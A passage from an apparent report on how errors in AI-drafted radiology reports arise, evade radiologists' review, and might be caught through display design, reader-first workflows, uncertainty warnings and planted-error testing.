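In Barez and colleagues' survey of work on chains of thought, 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. Even when a chain of thought is coherent, a reviewer can safely use it only as a list of claims to check against the medical image.

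A reviewer can learn more from an incoherent trace than from a coherent one. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reasoning more often pointed to one answer and ended with another when a cue favoured the wrong answer. If the reasoning describes a clear lung and the model then reports pneumonia, the reviewer should look for something else that could have suggested pneumonia, such as the request or an earlier report. The final answer may still be right, because models sometimes make a mistake in the text and then continue as if they had corrected it. Image cues produced these contradictions less often, so their absence offers little reassurance that an image cue didn't influence the answer.

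A wrong visual detail shows that at least one statement about the image is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on that statement. In one geometry problem, two models mistook a pair of equal angles for a pair that adds up to 180°. They applied a valid rule to this misreading and answered 130° instead of 50°. But in the test by Bhowal and colleagues, changing left to right usually didn't change the answer, although the test had only 29 such questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

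The reviewer therefore has to correct the detail and check whether the film still supports the conclusion. If a trace reports a pneumothorax on the left because of a line that is on the right, changing the side in the report isn't enough. The line may be a fold of skin, and the model may have mentioned it only because the request suggested a pneumothorax.

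## How errors pass through AI-drafted radiology reports

A radiologist who works from an AI draft reads the images, corrects the text and signs the report. Any error that remains becomes part of the patient's record. How easily the radiologist can find an error depends heavily on how the draft describes the finding, and some errors are findings that the draft omits.

### From image to signature

MAIRA-X, the chest X-ray system that Sharma and colleagues developed at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, can receive a side view, an earlier X-ray and report, and the doctor's reason for the scan along with the current film. Radiologists use the same information, and they need something to compare in order to describe a change. But a model could repeat findings from the accompanying text without detecting them on the current film.

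In this made-up example, a patient had a small pneumothorax on the right yesterday. Today the patient has a fever, and the doctor orders another X-ray with the note "possible pneumonia". The table compares the AI-drafted report with the new X-ray.

| Draft | Film | Likely source of the error | How a radiologist could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small right pneumothorax, unchanged" | The pneumothorax has grown | Yesterday's report | Compare the two films |
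| "Hazy patch at the right base, likely pneumonia" | The right base is clear | The doctor's request | Look at the right base |
| "No pleural effusion" | There is a little fluid on the left | A stock normal sentence | Check both sides for fluid |
| Nothing about the feeding tube | The tip of the tube is in the airway | The model missed the tip or left it out | Search the whole film |

The invented patch is the easiest error to catch, because the draft gives its location. The false comparison is harder, because the pneumothorax is where the draft says it is. Checking the denial takes a short search, but the sentence names what to look for. Nothing in the draft directs the radiologist to the feeding tube, which could deliver liquid food into a lung.

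The impression will probably repeat any errors in the findings. Once the radiologist signs the report, it can also become an input for the next draft. If yesterday's report wrongly described a pneumothorax as small and today's repeats the error, the model drafting tomorrow's report could receive both.

Developers also train new models on signed reports, so an error that reviewers often miss can become part of the next model's language prior. Signed reports contain errors even without AI drafts. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, radiologists found at least one error in about 15% of the original reports.

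### Findings the scan does not support

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, measured how often report generators miss findings and how often they add false ones. Their method uses a language model to split a generated report and a radiologist's report of the same scan into single findings. It then matches the findings that concern the same thing and grades any differences by how urgently someone would need to act. The main score is

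$$\text{significant errors} = \text{missed findings} + \text{unsupported findings}$$

where a finding also counts as missed if the generated report contradicts it. The score leaves out routine findings, which need no follow-up.

In one illustration, a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism). The generated report omits "no pulmonary embolism", states that there is no fluid in the lungs although the radiologist reported some, and adds a pneumonia that the radiologist did not report. These are two missed findings and one unsupported finding. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is the most serious error because that finding answered the doctor's question.

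Corbière and colleagues compared 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. The template omits every abnormality but never includes a false one. Radiologists often start from a similar text, so the comparison is a fair test of whether an AI draft improves on what they already use.

On the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model had 2.08. Three of the ten models beat the template. The CT models did much worse, with 38 of their 41 results across four datasets worse than the template's. They correctly reported at most 38% of the significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported findings per report.

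Some of the additions clearly came from learned priors. On one dataset, 84% of the reports generated by the CT model Merlin said that the patient had had a hysterectomy. The figure was 86% among cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate.

Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the cases where the radiologist mentioned it and 49% of the cases where the radiologist did not. For a third model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. If a reader thought there was an even chance of atelectasis, these rates mean that a report of it from CT-CHAT should raise the probability to only 54%, while one from NV-Reason-CT should raise it to 81%. A hospital can use a set of old scans and reports to make the same calculation for any common finding.

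The comparison treats the radiologist's report as the truth, so some "unsupported" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues calculated that, on two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be wrongly counted as errors for even the best-placed model to match the template.

The method also grades errors somewhat harshly. Radiologists who checked a sample of 60 studies agreed with 93.6% of the errors it flagged but downgraded a quarter of those it had rated significant.

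### How good the drafts are

A specialised chest X-ray model can come much closer to radiologists. MAIRA-X was trained on 2.4 million studies from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists rated its drafts and the original reports for 561 studies, with three radiologists per study, without knowing which reports came from the AI. They called an error critical if it might affect the patient's care or require a call to the doctor.

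| Share of reports (%) | MAIRA-X drafts | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error, first ratings | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| No critical error, after senior review | 96.9 | 98.8 |
| No change needed | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| At least one omission | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| At least one wrong sentence | 12.3 | 11.0 |

The difference in critical errors on the first ratings was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.9). Sharma and colleagues also report that 97.4% of sentences in the drafts were free of errors, compared with 97.7% in the originals. The closeness of these figures is misleading because they don't count missing sentences. The drafts' main weakness was omissions, where they were 4.7 points worse than the originals, compared with 1.3 points worse for wrong sentences.

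The second row of the table comes from the three most senior radiologists, who re-examined every report that anyone had flagged as having a critical error. They dismissed many of the flags, which lowered the critical error rate for both kinds of report, but proportionally more for the originals. Drafts had critical errors about 1.5 times as often as originals in the first ratings, and about 2.6 times as often after senior review. The second ratio is uncertain because it rests on roughly 17 drafts and 7 originals.

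Over 80% of the errors that radiologists flagged were each flagged by only one of the three reviewers. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to differences in reporting preferences and in how serious an error must be before a radiologist flags it. Those differences probably explain much of the disagreement, but some of the flagged items must have been real errors that two of the three radiologists missed, even though their task was to find errors.

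For most other systems, the evidence is weaker. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Only 36 reported a clinically relevant outcome such as errors, acceptability or time, and only 15 examined drafting under a clinician's supervision. Most of the technical studies also did not properly account for cases where the model produced no report or an unusable one, which may make the models look better than they are.

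The largest comparison in the review, by Hong and colleagues, used 8,580 ratings of chest X-ray reports. Readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They found false positives in 11.3% of AI reports and 9.7% of radiologists' reports, and false negatives in 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports. The review's summary table lists 971 AI false positives, which matches the 11.3% rate, but one passage gives the number as 1,527, which would be 17.8%.

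In Hong and colleagues' study, the AI's larger disadvantage was in false positives, whereas MAIRA-X's was in omissions. Drafting models don't all fail in the same way, so a hospital needs figures for its own system, which should count invented and missed findings separately.

### Why omissions survive review

A radiologist can check a false statement in a draft against the film. When the draft omits an abnormality, they have to find it as if there were no draft. They may also search less carefully because the draft looks complete, much as the detector's boxes made people worse at finding unmarked targets in Matzen and colleagues' experiment.

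A partly correct report may be especially reassuring. Sharma and colleagues show a report that correctly described a moderate pneumothorax on the left and a chest tube, but left out a slight flattening of the heart's edge. The flattening was a possible sign of a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and can quickly be fatal. A radiologist who checked each sentence against the film would have found them all true.

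Misplaced lines and tubes are another weak point. MAIRA-X reported them better than its predecessor did, but still poorly, probably because only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in its data were misplaced. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every line and tube on the image. They also warn that radiologists may approve an AI draft too early and miss what it leaves out, though they did not test for this automation bias.

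### What radiologists do with drafts

The MAIRA-X ratings apply to unedited drafts. To learn what reaches the patient, researchers have to examine the reports that radiologists sign.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested simulated AI drafts in a small pilot. A radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a draft for half of them and from a standard normal template for the other half. GPT-4 wrote each draft from the scan's original report rather than from the images, then planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

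An experienced radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the 59 usable final reports. Reports written with drafts averaged 0.27 errors (about 8 in 30 reports), and those written with templates averaged 0.38 (about 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts.

Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts may save time without reducing accuracy, but their data can't establish the claim about accuracy. Even if we treat every report as independent, the difference in errors with and without drafts has a margin of error of about 0.34 per report either way. The drafts could have prevented many errors or added about 0.2 per report, an increase of more than half.

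The pilot is also weak evidence of how well people check, because it counted the errors in the final reports but didn't report how many of the planted errors readers had removed. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than those of a model that drafts reports from scans. GPT-4 planted them by editing text, so some probably concerned findings that were obvious on the scan. A model working from the scan is more likely to miss faint findings, which the radiologist may miss for the same reason.

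The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether it was true or not. That would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a missing one. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them had co-founded it.

A much larger study, covering more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, found fewer errors when radiologists used AI drafts. Aidoc released the preliminary results for its drafting system, First Read, on November 30, 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists reviewed the radiologists' reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read.

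| Type of scan | Clinically significant discrepancies with First Read (%) | Without First Read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3 | 4.8 |

These are large improvements, and the blinding is a strength. But Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups of radiologists and scans were similar. Random assignment would be the best way to ensure that.

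The rates also combine the AI's errors with the radiologists' own. First Read was associated with 20 fewer reports with a significant discrepancy per 1,000 CT reports. The drafts might, for example, have prevented 25 errors and introduced 5 that radiologists failed to remove, or prevented 40 and introduced 20. The overall benefit is the same, but in the second case most of the remaining errors would come from the AI, and better checking could do much more good. Telling these cases apart would require comparing each draft with the signed report and with an independent reading of the scan.

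An independent reading matters because the specialists in this study reviewed a finished report, so they may have missed the same omissions as the radiologist.

### Two hundred drafts

Neither study gives the share of AI errors that radiologists catch, so this example uses two hypothetical rates. Suppose radiologists review 200 drafts, and critical errors occur at the same rate as in MAIRA-X's drafts. Suppose also that the radiologists fully correct either 60% or 80% of the faulty drafts and add no errors of their own.

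| Out of 200 reports | Using the first ratings | Using the senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a critical error | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| Still wrong after a 60% catch rate | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Still wrong after an 80% catch rate | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Original reports with a critical error | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The catch rate at which signed drafts are as good as the original reports is

$$1 - \frac{\text{error rate of original reports}}{\text{error rate of drafts}}$$

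The required catch rate is 35% using the first ratings, so even fairly careless checking would be enough. It rises to 61% using the senior radiologists' ratings, and catching 60% of errors would then leave patients no better off than before. Whether drafts help patients therefore depends heavily on which ratings are closer to the truth, as well as on how well radiologists check.

A single catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose half of the faulty drafts have an omission and half have a wrong sentence, and radiologists catch 40% of the omissions and 80% of the wrong sentences. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but three-quarters of the remaining errors are omissions. If the hospital later checked for errors by rereading the signed text, it would miss most of them.

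### Checking only the text

A hospital could have another language model check the report before the radiologist signs it. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 1,200 finished reports, 900 of which contained errors that hospital staff had already identified. It compared a simple request to list errors with a six-step prompt covering anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between findings and impression, completeness, and terminology.

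The six-step prompt raised the average F1 score from 0.77 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.93. For interpretation errors, such as a conclusion that understates a serious finding, the average F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.75.

Such a checker could catch the hysterectomy Merlin reported in a report that also mentions a prostate, but not CT-CHAT's false atelectasis if the rest of the report were compatible with it, because a true report could read the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect something the reader failed to see on the image, or judge whether a diagnosis fits the scan.

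A consistency check would pass every sentence in the made-up draft about the patient with a fever, because the sentences agree with each other and the two abnormal findings also fit yesterday's report and the doctor's request. The completeness step might flag that the draft omits the feeding tube, if an earlier report mentioned it. But a model could satisfy that step by adding "feeding tube in standard position", which would replace an omission with a false statement.

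False alarms are another problem. Three-quarters of the test reports contained errors, far more than in normal practice. Li and colleagues estimated that if only 2% did, the checker would flag about 103 of every 1,000 reports. Of these, 88 would be false alarms, and the checker would still miss 5 of the 20 faulty reports. They warn that radiologists could stop paying attention to the flags. Unflagged reports also carry a risk, because the radiologist may take the lack of flags as evidence that someone has checked the film.

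### Approval and responsibility

In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and priority when it applies for approval. It does not allow the company to sell the device, and First Read was still investigational in November. The designation covers only chest X-rays, although the larger improvement in Aidoc's study was on CT.

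According to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), First Read would write preliminary reports for more than 100 findings. Most patients have few of these, so a draft that addressed them all would mostly list findings as absent, and those statements are slow to check.

AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes First Read as a way to reduce reporting time while leaving oversight and final approval to the radiologist. Sharma and colleagues also expect radiologists to verify every finding independently before they sign. Reducing reporting time partly conflicts with this verification, because a radiologist who checks every sentence and searches the whole film for omissions looks at as much as they would without the draft and can save time only on the writing.

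Even the time saving isn't certain. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which editing model-written impressions took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 for the radiologist baseline. In Acosta and colleagues' pilot, the median time fell by more than two minutes, but nobody measured whether readers saved that time on typing or on looking at the scan.

The radiologist who approves the final report is also accountable for it. The AI's draft could become evidence in a negligence case if the hospital keeps it. A radiologist who deletes a finding that later proves real would have to explain why they overruled the AI, and that prospect may lead some to keep findings they doubt. When the AI misses a finding, there is no such record, because the draft has no sentence for the radiologist to delete.

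## What to show reviewers so that they can catch errors

The radiologist is responsible for the signed report, but the hospital and the software company decide what appears beside the draft and when. The table compares five options. None has had more than a few small tests, and most of those tests used single answers rather than full draft reports.

| Option | What it lets a reviewer check | Cost in time | Evidence |
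|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the explanation | Which stated details a second model could not confirm | Probably a few seconds, unmeasured | One online study with people who could not see the picture |
| Background facts | Whether the answer still holds once a missing fact is supplied | More to read, unmeasured | One online experiment, with fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Comparison images | Whether the film looks like confirmed cases | Four more images to look at, unmeasured | One survey of physicians, with no gain when the AI was wrong |
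| Reading the film first | The AI's findings against the reviewer's own | None detected without a draft, probably some with one | Two small reader studies, with slight gains at best |
| Uncertainty warnings | Nothing directly, but they show where to look harder | Depends on how many cases carry a warning | One conference study, with a large gain in cancers found |

### Scoring the explanation against the picture

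He and colleagues designed two scores for people who have to judge a VLM's answer without seeing the picture, such as blind users asking about a photograph. To calculate Visual Fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms a detail. A VLM then answers them by looking at the image:

$$\text{Visual Fidelity} = \frac{\text{questions answered "yes"}}{\text{all questions}}$$

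Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation excludes the other possible answers. The method blanks out any mention of the answer options in the explanation. For each option $a$, another model then estimates the probability $p(a)$ that the remaining text implies it. If $a_0$ is the VLM's answer,

$$\text{Contrastiveness} = \frac{p(a_0)}{\sum_a p(a)}$$

In the clock example, the VLM answered "noon" when the photograph showed an afternoon. The checker confirmed half of the details, so Visual Fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied noon with a probability of 0.98, afternoon with 0.72 and morning with 0.01, and dawn added almost nothing. Contrastiveness was therefore

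$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01} \approx 0.57$$

and the product of the two scores was about 0.29. An older score for commonsense plausibility gave the same explanation 0.88. The 0.72 is especially useful, because it points to the right answer as one that the explanation fails to exclude.

He et al. tested the scores on people recruited online, with 30 participants per condition for each set of questions. Participants saw the question, the VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. For questions about everyday photographs, also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and disbelieved right ones 5.3 points less often. Few of the methods in earlier sections reduced both kinds of error.

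Either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only 2 to 4 points. The real scores also worked better than random numbers in the same display, so people were responding to the information in them. Calling the number "AI confidence" made little difference. A list of confirmed and unconfirmed details worked at least as well as the Visual Fidelity number, and a radiologist would probably find the list more useful because it shows what to look at. But people were less accurate with a list of the alternatives that the explanation hadn't ruled out than with the Contrastiveness number.

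Participants could also answer "unsure", but the researchers left those responses out of these rates. In a hospital, being unsure is often a good reason to look again, so the rates may miss some of the effect the scores would have there.

The checker is a VLM, GPT-4o by default. Experts who examined 210 of its questions judged 95% of its answers correct, but those questions were about ordinary photographs. On chest X-rays, the VLMs that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were not significantly better than a text-only model at telling true report sentences from false ones. If the checker shares the writer's language prior, it may confirm a false "no pneumothorax" and give it a full score. Neither score can reveal an omission, because both start from what the explanation mentions.

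The scores failed on GPT-4o's answers to VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The product of the scores was slightly higher on average for answers marked wrong than for those marked right, which He and colleagues blame on the answer key. They inspected 20 answers marked wrong whose Visual Fidelity was above 0.9 and judged 12 of them valid, including "downtown Toronto" where the key had "tall buildings". That explains much of the failure, but the other eight were real errors that still scored above 0.9. Of 20 such answers from each of the two other models, 15 and 17 were real errors. An explanation can describe the picture accurately and still support the wrong answer, as Kayser and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

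### Background facts and comparison images

Reviewers sometimes can't check an answer because the evidence they are shown leaves out a fact. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The AI answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film, but the paragraph doesn't say that Vikander is Swedish. In the paper's experiment, an early test of supplying such missing facts, 95 online participants each judged ten answers, three of which were wrong.

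When shown the missing background, people accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 61% without it (p = 0.01). They accepted 88% of the right answers either way. This is a better result than most rationales achieved, because people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Highlighting the key sentences brought no further improvement.

But people also seemed to become more confident when they were wrong (from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale), although the rise did not meet the corrected threshold for significance. Another group received a useful background paragraph for some questions and a related but useless one for others. They accepted 93% of right answers with the useful paragraphs and 74% with the useless ones. The useful paragraphs came from a dataset that identifies the necessary facts. A working system would have to find such paragraphs itself, and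 a poor search could do harm.

In radiology, reviewers could be shown the patient's history or an earlier film. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that such contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but they also treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same faint line, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

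Another approach is to show reviewers images instead of an explanation. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays from other patients in whom doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. The physicians could compare their patient's X-ray with these examples to decide whether the same diagnosis fit. Each of the 69 physicians, 25 of whom were radiologists, diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each experimental condition. The AI's diagnosis was correct for two-thirds of the X-rays.

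| Shown with the film | Accuracy when the AI was right (%) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (%) | Overall, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45 | 24 | 38 |
| AI diagnosis | 64 | 27 | 52 |
| AI diagnosis and saliency map | 65 | 25 | 52 |
| AI diagnosis and four comparison images | 69 | 27 | 55 |

With the comparison images, accuracy was 70% when the AI was right. Solomon and colleagues describe this as the highest overall accuracy, but across all cases the gain over showing the AI's diagnosis alone was about three points, which could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference. The most promising result is that physicians who felt unsure of their own diagnosis were right about 30% of the time with the images and 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone, though these groups must have been small. There seems to have been no later test of the method.

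The result may have been disappointing partly because all four images showed the diagnosis the AI had chosen. If a hazy patch could be pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung, four examples of pneumonia will look similar to the film whichever the patient has. Two examples of each would let the reader look for the difference, but nobody has tested this.

### Reading the film before the draft

When an AI misses something, the radiologist can become less likely to find it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestions were false negatives. Readers also spent less time looking at the relevant areas. If radiologists search the image before they see the AI's draft, a draft that looks complete can't lead them to end that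 search early.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether to show radiologists an AI's findings before or after they record their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings and confidence from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise. Neither group saw written rationales.

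The researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these findings, the radiologists who read first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who read first were right slightly less often, 94% of the time compared with 96%. Both differences could be due to chance.

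If the differences are real, their value depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was 6% of the time across all findings. At that rate, by the formula from the section on accepting wrong answers, reading first is worthwhile only if following the AI when it's wrong does about eight times as much harm as departing from it when it's right. That seems plausible for a missed pneumothorax, but reading first didn't clearly prevent missed findings, which were 17% with it and 16% without.

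Reading the image before seeing the AI's output also wastes some of the AI's help. The radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. Most of their revisions added something the AI had flagged and they had overlooked, so revising more often might have helped. Those who saw the AI's output from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, reading first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image.

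A 2026 mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues is less encouraging about errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS categories by one step without telling the six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's category first, they followed the wrong one in 36.1% of cases. When they read the mammograms first, they changed a correct category to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The radiologists may have found a one-step change easy to justify.

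Saliency maps halved both rates, to about 17% or 18%, but the session with maps always came last, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also created the errors by changing the category the AI predicted. If the map still reflected the original prediction, the mismatch could have revealed the error, whereas the map for a real error would match the wrong category.

Seeing the AI's output second can also reassure people without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their assessments. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

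The rule is easy to break by accident. In Germany's breast-screening programme, radiologists could see in the worklist whether the AI had labelled an examination normal before they opened it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations together in the AI software, then switched to other software for the rest. A hospital that wants an independent first reading has to hide such labels as well as the draft.

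Fogliato and colleagues' result on time may not apply to AI drafts, which save time partly because the radiologist starts from finished text. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers reported that CT reports averaged 13 minutes with an editable AI draft and 26 without AI. The paper leaves accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation. Radiologists who had to read the scan before seeing the draft would probably lose some of that saving.

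Filling in a blank structured form may save radiologists much of the time that an AI draft would. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) compared free text, a structured form and a form that an AI had already filled in. According to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, a chest X-ray took an average of 88 seconds with free text, 37 with the structured form and 25 with the AI-filled form, so most of the saving came from the form itself. The eight readers saw the same 35 films in each condition, and the conditions came in the same order, so they were faster partly because they knew the films. Even so, a radiologist could fill in a blank form and then compare it with the AI's version. This would also leave a record of the radiologist's first reading.

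RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a doctor-first arrangement in which the radiologist starts the diagnosis and the AI handles tasks such as writing the report. If the AI writes only from the radiologist's findings, it can't persuade the radiologist of a false finding, but it also can't point out a missed one.

### Showing when the model is unsure

A warning that the AI may be wrong can direct a reviewer's effort, though it doesn't help them check a particular sentence. The simplest such warning is the model's own confidence, but its usefulness varies by task. For one small VLM, He et al. found that confidence averaged 0.25 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on everyday photographs, but only 0.06 higher on university-level questions. The product of their explanation scores did slightly better on the harder questions, with a difference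 of 0.09. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence display tested on one kind of image will work on another.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The system sorts cases into three zones: one where the AI's positive result is reliable, one where its negative result is reliable, and one where the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

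| | No AI | Standard AI | AI with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity, %) | 61.7 | 73.3 | 95.0 |
| Negative readings that were right (%) | 66.4 | 71.1 | 94.6 |

These gains are very large, and they are the best evidence so far that showing uncertainty can prevent missed cancers. However, specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. If readers had caught a third more of all the cancers without raising more false alarms, the AUC would normally have risen too. Either the study was too small to detect the change, or readers called more cases suspicious in general. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

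The second row of the table also reflects a set of cases in which cancer was unusually common. Without AI, a third of the negative readings were wrong, which at a specificity of about 75% means that roughly half of the cases were cancers. In real screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so over 99% of negative readings would be right with or without the zones.

Warnings can also backfire, because reviewers may relax when they don't see one. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors before warnings are introduced. Afterwards, they catch 80% of the errors in drafts with a warning and 30% of the errors in the rest. If 60% of errors are in drafts with a warning, reviewers catch 60% overall. If only 30% are, they catch 45%, which is fewer than they caught without warnings. In this example, warnings help only if they cover more than 40% of errors. A hospital should therefore measure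 what share of the model's errors the warnings cover before it turns them on. It can do this with old cases and no reviewers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must supply such a system in a way that helps its overseers stay alert to automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

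This duty does not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* puts medical devices in the later group, and these devices would normally include software that drafts radiology reports.

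The clause calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. In the trial Sánchez describes, even physicians trained in AI literacy followed wrong advice, so a hospital could warn its staff about automation bias and still miss many errors.

### Choosing a display and testing it

1. **Find out how the drafts fail.** Compare a few hundred old drafts with independent readings of the scans, and count invented findings, false denials, wrong comparisons and omissions separately.

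2. **Match the display to the most harmful error.** For invented findings, show the location on the film, since text with a saliency map did better than text alone in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. For wrong comparisons, put the earlier film beside the new one. For omissions, have the radiologist read first, because nothing attached to the draft's sentences can point to a missing one. Where the evidence is text, link to the source, and where a diagnosis is in doubt, consider adding the case against it.

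3. **Plant errors in a trial before launch.** Make two versions of each case, one with a correct draft and one with an error of a kind the model really makes, and show each radiologist only one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used matched versions like these with residents in breast imaging, who chose the right management for 84.0% of cases with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Any rationale, map or confidence figure must fit the planted error, or it will give the error away. Begin with some correct drafts, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Sánchez reports that their very experienced readers then rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

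4. **Compare the new display with the plain draft.** Measure how many planted errors reach the signed report, how many correct sentences radiologists needlessly change, and how long they take. Decide beforehand how much extra time each additional error caught is worth. To detect a fall in missed errors from 50% to 35%, each display needs about 170 judgements of planted errors, or 17 from each of ten radiologists.

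5. **Keep planting a few errors in routine work.** Tell radiologists that this happens, but not when. The software must hold every planted draft until someone has removed the error, and should then show the radiologist what they missed. Fifty planted errors a month give a catch rate with a margin of about 14 points either way, and three months' worth narrows it to 8. If the rate falls below the level the hospital chose before launch, it should withdraw the display or go back to reports without AI drafts until it finds the cause.
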